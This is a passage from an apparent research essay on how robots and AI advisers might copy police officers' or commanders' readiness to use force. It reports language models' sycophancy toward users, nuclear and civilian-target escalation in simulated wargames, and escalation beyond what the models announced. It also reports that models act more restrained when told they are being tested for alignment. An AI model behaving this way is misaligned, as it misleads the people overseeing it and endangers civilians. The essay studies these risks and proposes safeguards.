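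Slow reactions can also make force swing up and down instead of settling. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, added a time lag to Richardson's equations. They proved that a balance that satisfies αβ > kl still becomes unstable if the lag is too long, because each side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. When the two sides are identical, the longest safe lag is π/(2(α + k)), or about 0.87 seconds with invented values of α = 1 and k = 0.8 per second. A robot that copies an officer waits for her to react to the man before reacting, so it acts on older information than a robot that watches him directly.

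### Does a show of force make people give in?

The police model assumes that more force always meets more resistance. Many officers would reply that a strong show of force makes people give in, so a robot that joined in could end an encounter sooner. In the model, this would mean a lower b. For the robot that copies half of the officer's force, b would have to fall by a sixth to bring the loop gain back to 1, and by a third for the encounter to calm down as fast as it would without the robot.

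*Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (Home Office, 2025) has the best figures in favour of this view. In the year to March 2025, officers who drew or otherwise used a Taser did not discharge it in 92% of the reports that gave the type of use. Officers reported aiming firearms 6,884 times and firing them four times. Many people evidently stop resisting when an officer points a weapon at them. But the figures do not show how many would have complied with a calm request, or how many became hostile because they saw the weapon.

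Barak Ariel and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested the effect of a visible weapon with the City of London police. Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly chose 400 front-line shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Compared with officers on the shifts without Tasers, officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often, and colleagues working alongside them without Tasers used force 19% more often. Officers drew the Tasers only nine times and shocked two people, so discharges explain very little of the increase.

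Ariel believes that the sight of the weapon made suspects more aggressive and that officers then responded, a loop like the one in the model. He points out that injuries to suspects did not rise. *The less than lethal weapons effect*, the journal article on the trial, also reports fewer complaints on the Taser shifts (five) than on the others (nine). Assaults on officers doubled, but only from three to six. According to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Police Federation, which represents officers, called this a tiny number to support such a large claim. The Federation also argued that officers with Tasers go to more dangerous incidents. Random selection made the shifts alike at the start, but dispatchers could still send Taser carriers to the worst calls afterwards, which may account for some of the 48%.

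The trial and the national figures can both be right, because wearing a Taser may make hundreds of ordinary encounters slightly more hostile, while aiming one at a violent man may end a few dangerous ones. Most of the time, a robot that patrols with a visible nozzle is like an officer who is wearing a Taser but not aiming it.

Laboratory experiments give the idea of deterrence some support. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize had students play a game for points in which each player could either challenge a partner for the whole prize or defer. If both challenged, they fought, and the loser lost twice the value of the prize. Before each round, players could spend points to become stronger for that round. The partners were in fact a computer program, so the researchers could control how aggressive they were.

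Aggression deterred players when extra strength cost more than the prize. They challenged 46% of the partners who had challenged them last time and 58% of those who had deferred. At a medium price, a partner's aggression made no clear difference to how often players challenged, although in one of the two experiments they bought extra strength more often when facing aggressive partners (37% vs. 26%). At a low price, players again challenged aggressive partners less often (70% vs. 85%), but Benard and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to players becoming bolder towards peaceful partners rather than more afraid of aggressive ones.

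Aggression did not make players more likely to challenge back in any of these conditions. This is evidence against the assumption that force always provokes resistance. But the participants were students playing for points, and Benard and colleagues suggest the game may not have made anyone angry enough to want revenge. A man who thinks a robot is about to hurt him has more at stake, and he may be too drunk or confused to weigh the odds. Police officers in England and Wales listed alcohol as a factor in 37% of their use-of-force reports.

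Deterrence also depends on what happens after someone gives in. Suppose the man outside the shop raises his empty hands while the officer, still frightened, keeps shouting. A robot that watched the man could stop at once, but one that copied the officer would keep advancing until she calmed down. The man would learn that surrendering had gained him nothing. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

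## By what technical routes could a robot come to copy its partner?

In the loop-gain model, a robot copies a share m of the officer's force, but the model does not specify a mechanism. An engineer could produce this copying deliberately by linking the robot's movements to the officer's. It could also arise by accident in software that infers what the officer wants, learns from officers' past choices or treats the officer's alarm as a sign of danger. Police and armed forces already use robots whose movements are linked to an operator's. Software that could copy by accident exists mostly in research, although some officers wear sensors that could supply it with data.

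### Direct links

One kind of link makes a machine point where a person looks. Military pilots have aimed sensors and weapons with head movements for many years. In the Apache attack helicopter, a pilot can select the helmet display as the reference line of sight, then aim by turning their head. Engineers have also built ground robots with cameras that follow a distant operator's head movements. A gun on such a mount would turn towards anything that startled the operator into looking.

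The Apache helicopter's controls separate aiming from permission to fire. Its manual, *TM 1-1520-238-10*, lists one switch that selects the sight and another that supplies arming power to the Hellfire missiles, so a pilot doesn't arm a missile by turning to look at something. A police robot could likewise have a nozzle that follows the officer's gaze and a valve that stays shut until she gives a separate command. But an aimed nozzle already threatens the person in front of it. To keep the robot from copying that threat too, the designer would have to link only the camera to her gaze.

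In a follow-me mode, the robot tracks a person and keeps a set distance from her, as hobby drones have long been able to do. If the officer outside the shop strides towards the man, a robot that follows two metres behind her will advance on him too, without estimating the danger. A minimum distance from the man would prevent this if it took priority over the set distance from the officer.

Other ground robots take radio commands. NextGen Defense describes the US Army's eight-wheeled load carrier, the S-MET, as radio-controlled. In Ukraine, a robot with a machine gun defended a road junction for 45 days while its operator sat about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault for six weeks* (2026). Such a robot aims where its operator aims and has no partner beside it to copy.

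The Kent County Sheriff's Office in Michigan has linked its deputies' body cameras to its drones. DroneXL (2026) reports that when a deputy presses a button on the camera, the nearest of three rooftop drones flies to the deputy. The drones reach the scene before deputies about 90% of the time. Staff in an intelligence centre monitor and control the drones, but any human review has to happen in the seconds between the button press and take-off.

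The drone is obeying a command when the deputy presses a button. It would be mirroring the deputy if it responded to the deputy drawing a gun, and the parts needed for this exist. Shute and Mecray (2024), in *Law Enforcement Tools to Detect, Document, and Communicate Use of Service Weapons*, rate holster sensors as a mature technology. These sensors detect when an officer draws a gun, but usually not whether the officer points or fires it. Motorola Solutions (2017) announced a radio link that alerts the command centre when an officer draws. Axon's version signals all nearby Axon cameras to start recording, and keeps signalling for 30 seconds to reach the cameras of officers who arrive late, according to *How Axon’s Signal Sidearm alerts nearby Axon body cameras to begin recording*, an article by Wyllie that Axon sponsored. Drawing a gun can therefore already activate colleagues' equipment,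 though only to make a record.

CJTTEC, the US testing centre that published Shute and Mecray's review, also describes drones that launch automatically when an external sensor triggers them. If a department connected a holster sensor to one of these drones, drawing a pistol would send the drone over the suspect. Kent County's sheriff's office sees its drones as something like a de-escalation tool because one suspect gave up after he saw a drone above him, but a confused or terrified person might react differently. In a safer design, the holster signal would start cameras and alert a supervisor, and a person would decide whether to do anything the suspect could see or hear.

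### One setting for many weapons

Armies also link many weapons to one commander's decision. Weapons control status is a setting that determines when air-defence weapons, including soldiers' rifles, may fire. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual on defence against drones, defines three settings:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on the orders of a proper higher authority.
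- **Weapons tight:** engage only drones identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- **Weapons free:** engage any drone not positively identified as friendly under those rules.

The Army published a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81*.

In the 2023 edition, a brigade's air-defence staff set the status, either for all air threats or separately for drones, helicopters and planes. If nobody can identify a drone, soldiers must leave it alone under weapons tight but should shoot it down under weapons free. Switching from tight to free therefore makes every weapon under that status more aggressive at once, even though nobody has learned anything new about the drone. If automated guns received the status over a network, one alarmed commander could escalate all of them.

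That would still be an order, and someone would be answerable for it. It would become mirroring if software worked out the setting from the behaviour of nearby soldiers, for example by switching to weapons free when it detected their gunfire.

The manual also contains a way to prevent this. It uses a separate colour code for the likelihood of an air attack, with white for improbable, yellow for probable, and red for imminent or under way. A red warning prepares units for an attack, but the control status still determines what they may shoot at. A robot that kept the two separate could copy an officer's alarm without copying her readiness to use force. The manual lets subordinate commanders raise the warning level for their own area but not lower it. A robot's designer might want the reverse for force, letting the officer beside the robot lower its limit at any time but requiring someone else's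 approval to raise it.

### Guessing what the partner wants

Intent inference means working backwards from a person's actions to her goal. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It then estimates how likely her actions would be under each goal, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Finally, it picks an action that helps with the most likely goal.

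Suppose the robot begins with an 80% probability that the officer wants to talk to the man and a 20% probability that she wants to subdue him. Its designers have found that officers draw a pistol in 5% of encounters where they want to talk and 50% of those where they want to subdue someone. When she draws, the probability that she wants to subdue him rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. The robot then blocks the man's way out to help her subdue him. But she may have drawn only to protect herself while she went on talking, in which case the robot is trying to trap a man she did not want to subdue.

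The US Army Research Laboratory has worked on software that would let a drone act on a soldier's reactions without any command. Federal News Network describes a drone that could infer from a soldier's pupil size that an area needs checking, and fly there. The software could also detect an extreme rise in heart rate, assume that the soldier was in danger and send help. The laboratory's tools record what soldiers look at, along with their pupil size, heart activity and other signals, according to the US Army's *The Eyes Have It* (2021). At that stage, the drone was still a goal, and researchers were collecting data in experiments, many of them in virtual reality. Such a drone could respond the same way whether a soldier panicked at a slammed door or came under fire.

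A robot can also infer what a person values. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which used simulations and human participants, a robot recommends actions and a person makes the final decision. One version of the robot adapts its reward function, the weights it gives to different outcomes, to match the person's.

This method could change a robot's advice about force without anyone intending it. Suppose that grabbing a man would save ten minutes of talking but carry a 20% risk of injuring him. A robot that treats an injury as equal to 100 lost minutes counts that risk as 20 lost minutes, so it recommends talking. After months with an impatient officer, it treats an injury as equal to only 40 lost minutes. The same risk now counts as 8 lost minutes, so the robot recommends grabbing him. The designer could prevent this by fixing the weight on injury and letting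 the robot adapt only to harmless preferences, such as the officer's usual route. The robot could also wait for an explicit request before helping with any goal that involved force.

### Learning from officers' choices

Imitation learning trains a machine to reproduce the choices people made in recorded situations. In its simplest form, the training data are N pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. The machine's policy π gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy's internal settings, θ, to minimise:

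L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

L is low when the policy gives high probabilities to what people did. The formula does not account for whether an action was lawful, necessary or wise. If officers fired in k out of n situations that give the machine identical inputs, L is lowest when the policy fires with probability k/n.

A policy that perfectly fitted the sessions in the simulator experiment by DeCarlo et al. would fire at the man with the phone with probability 0.49 beside calm colleagues and 0.92 beside colleagues who were shooting. Nobody has trained such a policy, but an engineer who did would teach a machine contagious fire without programming it to copy anyone.

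A policy would also learn officers' thresholds for force. Suppose one officer uses force when she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that a person is armed, while another waits until 40%. The first officer's recordings will include force at 25% and 30%, and a policy trained on them will use force at those levels too, although nobody wrote down the 20% threshold. The recruits in Dallas seem to have picked up their trainers' thresholds in a similar way. If a department trained a robot on its use-of-force reports, the officers who used force most often would supply the most examples.

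There is no public evidence that any police or military robot has learned to use force by this method. Removing the partner's actions from the input would not prevent copying on its own, because a microphone would still pick up the partner's shouts and shots. The designer could add recordings in which a partner fires wrongly, and have expert reviewers label holding fire as the correct choice. Tactical Science proposed a similar range exercise for human trainees. Replaying each recording with only the partner's behaviour changed would then show whether the policy still copied.

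### Systems tuned to one person

Some military researchers want AI systems to resemble particular people. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds a programme called In the Moment, which compares ordinary AI decision-makers with ones adjusted to match key attributes of human decision-makers. DARPA (2022) planned to begin with medical triage in small units and then move on to mass-casualty events. The second phase instead deals with cybersecurity, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of the companies developing the software.

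Kitware's system uses a language model to score each option on the chosen attributes, and a statistical model then turns the scores into a recommendation. A few examples of someone's decisions are enough to adapt it to that person's style.

Developers can also change a model's decisions without training, by describing an attribute in its instructions. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car injures a thief and a person who had tried to stop the thief. The unadjusted model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When instructed to give weight to what people morally deserve, the same model treated the other person first.

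*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) reports tests of four language models on triage scenarios in which each answer represents a high or low level of some attribute. Without adjustment, the models chose the answer that matched the target level about half the time, as expected if they gave the same answer whether the target was high or low. With adjustment, average accuracy rose to between 66% and 75%. For risk aversion, one model's accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5%, while another's did not improve. A language model may also lean towards its user's views without adjustment, a tendency called sycophancy.

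In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested whether people prefer a system that resembles them. They measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and showed them triage decisions by AI systems that resembled them to different degrees. When participants had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time.

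That is a strong preference between two machines, but it does not show how often medics would delegate a decision they could make themselves. Kitware reports a separate goal of raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% in the first phase to 85%. Participants in McVay and colleagues' study also trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

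The study involved people and AI decisions about triage, not robots or the use of force. But one of the attributes was how much someone prioritises their own safety in danger. In a police adviser, a high setting could mean recommending force earlier. If officers have the same preference as the medics, a nervous officer would choose an adviser with a high setting, which is also the one least likely to restrain her. A department could prevent this by setting one threshold for force for everyone and letting officers adjust only the adviser's other settings.

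### Soldiers and AI that learn from each other

Copying could also build up over time if person and machine keep adapting to each other. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of a soldier and an AI system that do this. It tracks six quantities: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation (S), the human's trust in the AI (T), the human's mental workload and the AI's authority to act (U). Feedback from the human raises the AI's competence, and feedback from the AI raises the human's expertise. The AI's authority changes at the rate:

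dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

Here σ is uncertainty about the environment, and the k values weight the terms. In their worked example, trust (T) starts at 0.40, shared awareness (S) at 0.25 and σ at 0.35, with k₁ = 0.45, k₂ = 0.35 and k₃ = 0.25. The shared awareness and uncertainty terms are both 0.0875 and cancel, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18, from trust alone.

Maathuis and Cools define shared awareness (S) as how closely the human's and the AI's pictures of the situation match. The pictures can match even when both are wrong. An AI that adopted a soldier's exaggerated view of a threat would increase S, and therefore its own authority. To prevent this, a designer could replace S with a measure of how often the AI's past judgements had proved correct.

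The worked example is an invented cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The human and the AI have an hour to assess proportionality by weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Their assessment is favourable for only 44% of that hour, so the plan fails the model's legal test. Trust collapses faster than oversight can gradually reduce the AI's authority, which then drops sharply. Part of the result follows from an assumption that military advantage depends on how much authority the AI has. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values themselves and tested no soldiers, so the model shows only how such a team might behave.

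### Counting alarm as evidence

A robot could come to match an officer's escalation just by treating her alarm as evidence that the man is dangerous. It wouldn't need to imitate her actions or adapt to her personality.

Suppose that 5% of the people she stops in similar circumstances are armed, and that she draws her pistol on 60% of those who are armed and 6% of those who are not. She is then ten times as likely to draw if the man is armed, so her drawing has a likelihood ratio of 10. Out of 1,000 such people, she would draw on 30 of the 50 who were armed and 57 of the 950 who were not. When she draws, the chance that the man is armed is therefore 30/87, or 34%.

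When the robot's estimate of the probability that the man is armed reaches 34%, it sounds an alert. The officer hears it, aims at the man and shouts. The robot counts her reaction as new evidence, again with a likelihood ratio of 10, and so multiplies the odds that he is armed by 10 a second time.

| What the robot has counted | Odds that the man is armed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.053 | 5% |
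| The officer draws | 0.53 | 34% |
| She reacts to the robot's alert | 5.3 | 84% |
| She reacts to a second alert | 53 | 98% |

The robot has learned nothing new about the man since she drew her pistol. It mistakenly uses the same likelihood ratio for her second reaction as for her first. The correct ratio is the probability that she would aim and shout after an alert if he is armed, divided by the probability that she would do so if he is unarmed. If the alert would have made her react in either case, the ratio is 1 and the probability that he is armed should stay at 34%.

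The simulator experiment suggests that a second reaction may be only weak evidence of a weapon. After their colleagues fired, 92% of officers shot the unarmed man. Even if every officer would have shot an armed man, the likelihood ratio of those shots would be at most 1/0.92, or about 1.09. That would raise the robot's estimate from 34% to 36%, far short of 84%. The officers expected a gunfight, so the ratio could be higher in calmer encounters.

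Army researchers have considered pooling the reactions of a whole squad. Fox News describes a system that could combine soldiers' responses to something they all see and then send a drone, call for air support or direct fire at a target. If the chance of a threat was 5% and each soldier was three times as likely to react when there was a threat as when there wasn't, five independent reactions would raise that chance to 93%. But if one soldier shouted and the other four flinched at the shout, their reactions would add no evidence, and the chance would rise only to 14%.

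An Army researcher told AFCEA that any single bodily signal is ambiguous, and that combining several should resolve the ambiguity. Heart rate, breathing and pupil size together may well show that a soldier is afraid, but they cannot show that the fear is justified, because a false alarm can change all three.

Pooling reactions this way is still a research idea, but police already use holster sensors that report a drawn gun. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a robot would need to record what prompted each reaction and stop treating its partner's alarm as evidence once it had issued its own alert. The alert could also separate the two sources, for example by announcing that the officer has drawn her gun but the camera has detected no weapon. Ignoring the officer's alarm after an alert would sometimes discard real information, such as when she then spots a knife. She could still tell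 the robot about the knife, and it could count her report as a new observation of the man.

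## Do language models lean toward force when their user does?

A language model that advises an officer or a commander could copy that person's lean toward force through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with its user. Researchers have measured sycophancy on opinions, arithmetic and medical questions, and others have put language models in charge of simulated wars, but very few have measured sycophancy in those wars. The results below come from language models that answered in text, in two cases alongside human players, and none involved a robot.

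### How training produces agreement

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers. Finally they train it on human approval, by showing people pairs of answers and asking which they prefer. A common method uses those choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

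P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training could turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in a language model. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and raters pick the one that agrees with them in 60% of comparisons. That answer's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the agreeable answer grow by a factor of e^(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 60, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time.

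In practice raters also reward accuracy, and much of the sycophancy seems to form before models are trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests per model, and training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of whether a model adopts the user's stated opinion, the models scored 71–72% after learning to predict text, 80–92% after fine-tuning on examples and 92–94% at the end of training. Larger commercial models may differ.

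Fine-tuning on example answers is a form of imitation learning, the method that could also teach a robot an officer's threshold for force. A police department that buys an AI adviser trained without approval ratings could therefore still get a sycophantic one.

### Current rates

How often models side with their users depends on the test. In one common test, the user states an opinion on a philosophical question and then offers two answers. A model that ignored the user would match the opinion about half the time. According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Gemma 2 27B matched it in 59.7% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in 84%. In a different test, users disputed correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate arguments. The finished models that Yang and colleagues examined gave in 43% to 68% of the time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*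 (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an earlier study of seven model families, in which models agreed with a simple statement of a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people discussed economic and social decisions with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first leaning, but its advice still tended to move people's choices away from that leaning. Compared with 102 other models, the chatbot was about average in sycophancy, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

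Some conditions that increase sycophancy are common in police and military work. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found more sycophancy on questions without a correct answer and when the prompt attributed a view to an authority. When OpenAI's o3-mini answered directly, it dropped a correct answer for the user's suggestion 5% of the time, and for a Stanford professor's 22% of the time. Using force is often a judgement call, and a commander has authority, although the professor in this test was a third person, not the user. All three models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave in to a wrong opinion more often when it came up over several rounds, as it might if an officer kept insisting that a man was dangerous.

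Step-by-step reasoning made most of the now-old models that Feng and colleagues tested less likely to simply agree with the user. The rate of such agreement fell from 5% to about 1% for o3-mini, but rose from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some cases the reasoning also disguised the agreement with one-sided arguments or faulty calculations. A commander could not treat a careful-looking explanation as proof that the adviser had thought independently.

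### Aggression and mirroring

People often run together two claims about language models and war: that the models are aggressive by themselves, and that they become more aggressive when the prompt leans that way. A simple equation separates them:

R = A + mU

R is the force the model recommends, and U is how strongly its user favours force, with zero for a neutral user. A is therefore the force the model recommends to a neutral user. The slope m measures how much the model mirrors its user, like the share that the robot copies in the loop-gain model.

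A model that recommended a strike to everyone would have a high A and an m of zero, because its advice, though dangerous, would be the same for a calm officer as for a frightened one. A model with a low A and a high m would look safe in any test with neutral prompts, but would favor force when advising the frightened officer outside the shop.

### What models do without a push

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

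Payne ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only through simulated accidents, which sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one.

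Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no language model ever chose one. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, as the police model of loop gain assumes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The number of games was also small.

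Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises at American universities. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round ones. The chosen actions became more severe between rounds for every model and for the students, who were in the middle of the range. Students are a weak stand-in for commanders, but this shared increase may mean that some of the escalation in simulations comes from the scenarios, which give any player reasons to do more as a crisis develops.

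The justifications the models generated were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk, even as their choices became more severe. A commander who judged the advice by its tone could miss the escalation.

Other simulations have tested whether models comply with the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The rise could reflect the simulated countries repeatedly reacting to each other's actions, or a growing tolerance for harm as the conflict went on.

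Newer models look less uniformly aggressive than the 2024 studies suggested, and their behaviour depends heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended games that it lost all four. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 21. Newer models can also conceal escalation. Once Payne's games reached nuclear levels, Claude usually escalated further than it had announced. The scenarios differ too much between studies to establish a trend, but if a model's advice changes easily with the situation, it might also change to suit the user.

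### Prompts that lean toward force

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, measured how framing affects escalation. They built a game about American pressure to acquire Greenland, in which eight models took turns as the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions. Four counted as escalation: military threats or build-up, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. The other four were a cooperative offer, an appeal to an institution, an appeal to values and a concession.

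With a neutral prompt in English, 10.7% of actions were escalatory. When the prompt framed the scenario around possible American coercion, the share rose to 28.6%. All eight models showed an increase, but its size varied widely. On an index that also counts lies and norm violations, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.061 to 0.077 and Kimi K2.6 from 0.065 to 0.248.

A third prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, and produced 10.9% escalation, almost the same as the neutral rate. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing can offset coercive framing, but they tested the two framings in separate prompts. To show an offset, they would need to compare the coercive prompt with one that contained both framings.

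The exact figures may also be unreliable. Of the 2,572 English games, 317 look like trial runs by a stand-in program. The simulator recorded a cooperative offer whenever its connection to a model failed, which would make the escalation rates too low. Neither problem is likely to explain why all eight models escalated more under the coercive frame.

The Greenland result shows that a prompt can move models towards force, but it is only partial evidence that they mirror their users. The prompt changed the situation, not the wishes of a user asking for advice. The rates also combine all six roles, so they include Danish responses to American pressure. A model that recommends a Danish build-up because the United States may use force is responding to a threat, just as a robot outside the shop might respond to the man rather than the officer. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found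 that models took more risks in military scenarios when the prompt described the situation as a loss, but that prompt also changed the situation rather than the user's wishes.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language of the prompt, which has no bearing on the facts. Nine models advised Alpha, an imaginary country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a contest with Beta, which had none. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. Each model made the decision 30 times per language in each of three situations. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the model launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

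| Model | Alpha far behind | Scores level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

Translating the prompt into French or Portuguese raised Gemini Pro's launch rate to 100% when Alpha was far ahead, so translation is not a general safeguard. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt for the same situation, and it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

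In the original English runs with Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral words, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent notes that this comparison cannot show whether the moral words caused the restraint.

Changing the prompt's language cut one model's launch rate from 93% of runs to 17%. This is not mirroring either, because a prompt's language doesn't express a preference for force, but it suggests that a sentence about what the commander wants could plausibly have a large effect too. To test whether a hawkish commander makes a model launch more often, an experimenter should use a model with a lower launch rate than GPT-5.2, which launched almost every time in the table and so had little room to go higher.

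Chupilkin came closer to testing a preference. The prompts set five features of the proposed war to low or high, in all 32 combinations, so the effect of each feature can be separated from the others. High public support raised the models' willingness to start the war by 0.60 standard deviations, while a high chance of success raised it by 1.14 and high civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81. But public support also helps a country keep fighting, so a leader has practical reasons to consider it. The model was also playing the leader, so it had no commander to please.

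### Do games say anything about real advice?

A critic could object that none of this resembles advice to a real commander. In Touchent's prompt, the model's leadership expects it to win, there is no mention of civilians, and a launch is the best move under the rules, so a model that launches every time may just be playing the game well.

Touchent replies that several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answer within the game, and that researchers already study models through wargames. This is a good practical reason for the format, but Touchent concedes part of the objection by giving it, because refusing is a form of restraint that the game removes.

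Other researchers are more cautious about what their scenarios show. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Adl and Williams write that their models are not real leaders but reproduce patterns in text about how leaders act. Payne considers simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Solopova and colleagues begin to do this with their student exercises.

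These replies are a better defence of comparisons between prompts than of the absolute rates. If a game makes models more warlike in both conditions, the difference between the conditions can still be informative. Chupilkin makes this argument for his own stylised scenario, and warns that its low scores do not show that models are safe for military use.

However, his main result shows that even a comparison can depend on the setting. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. The effect of public support halved, from 0.60 to 0.30 standard deviations. A safety test that models recognise as one could therefore underestimate how much they respond to what people want. A board game, in which nobody gets hurt,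 could overestimate it, so neither is a substitute for a realistic request for advice.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that varies only a commander's stated preference. The closest evidence on everyday conduct is a finding cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. The finding concerned personal advice, not the use of force.

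A simple experiment could test whether a language model leans toward force when its user does. The model would receive a realistic briefing and advise a commander, with no mention of a game or a test. Three versions of the prompt would differ only in one sentence, where the commander says she is inclined to strike, inclined to wait or undecided. All three would state that she has seen only the briefing, so her preference would add no evidence about the target. The model's estimate of the threat should therefore be the same in all three.

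Researchers could measure all three kinds of copying in the model's answers. The action it recommends would show whether it copies the commander's act, its estimate of the threat would show whether it copies her judgement, and its caveats and wording would show whether it copies her tone. Researchers should compare the version where she prefers force and the version where she prefers restraint separately with the version where she is undecided, because a model might follow her towards force but not towards restraint.

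If the model recommended a strike to an undecided commander 30% of the time, detecting a rise to 40% would take about 360 runs per version. That is a small number for a language model, and Chupilkin collected far more. But runs on one briefing would show only how the model handles that briefing, so researchers would need dozens of briefings, including some in which force was clearly justified and some in which it was clearly unlawful. *The Prompt War* (2025), which varied seven features of a proposed military intervention, shows how to change several things at once. Later versions could raise the commander's rank, have her repeat her preference over several messages, or replace her with the officer outside the shop.

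Human staff officers should answer the same prompts as the models, because they may defer to commanders too. A somewhat sycophantic model could still be more independent than the aide it replaces.

Some changes in a model's answer would be acceptable. A commander is entitled to choose among lawful options, and a good adviser will help her plan the one she prefers. But it would be wrong for the model to raise its estimate of the threat to suit her, or to leave out the option of waiting.

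## Do people become readier to use force when they work with a machine?

An adviser that sides with its user adds to escalation only if she then acts more forcefully than she would have alone. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot that favoured its users' first leanings made their choices less extreme on average. It seems natural to expect the opposite, since an adviser that gives a user reasons for the force she already favours could make her surer.

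### Advice that agrees with the user

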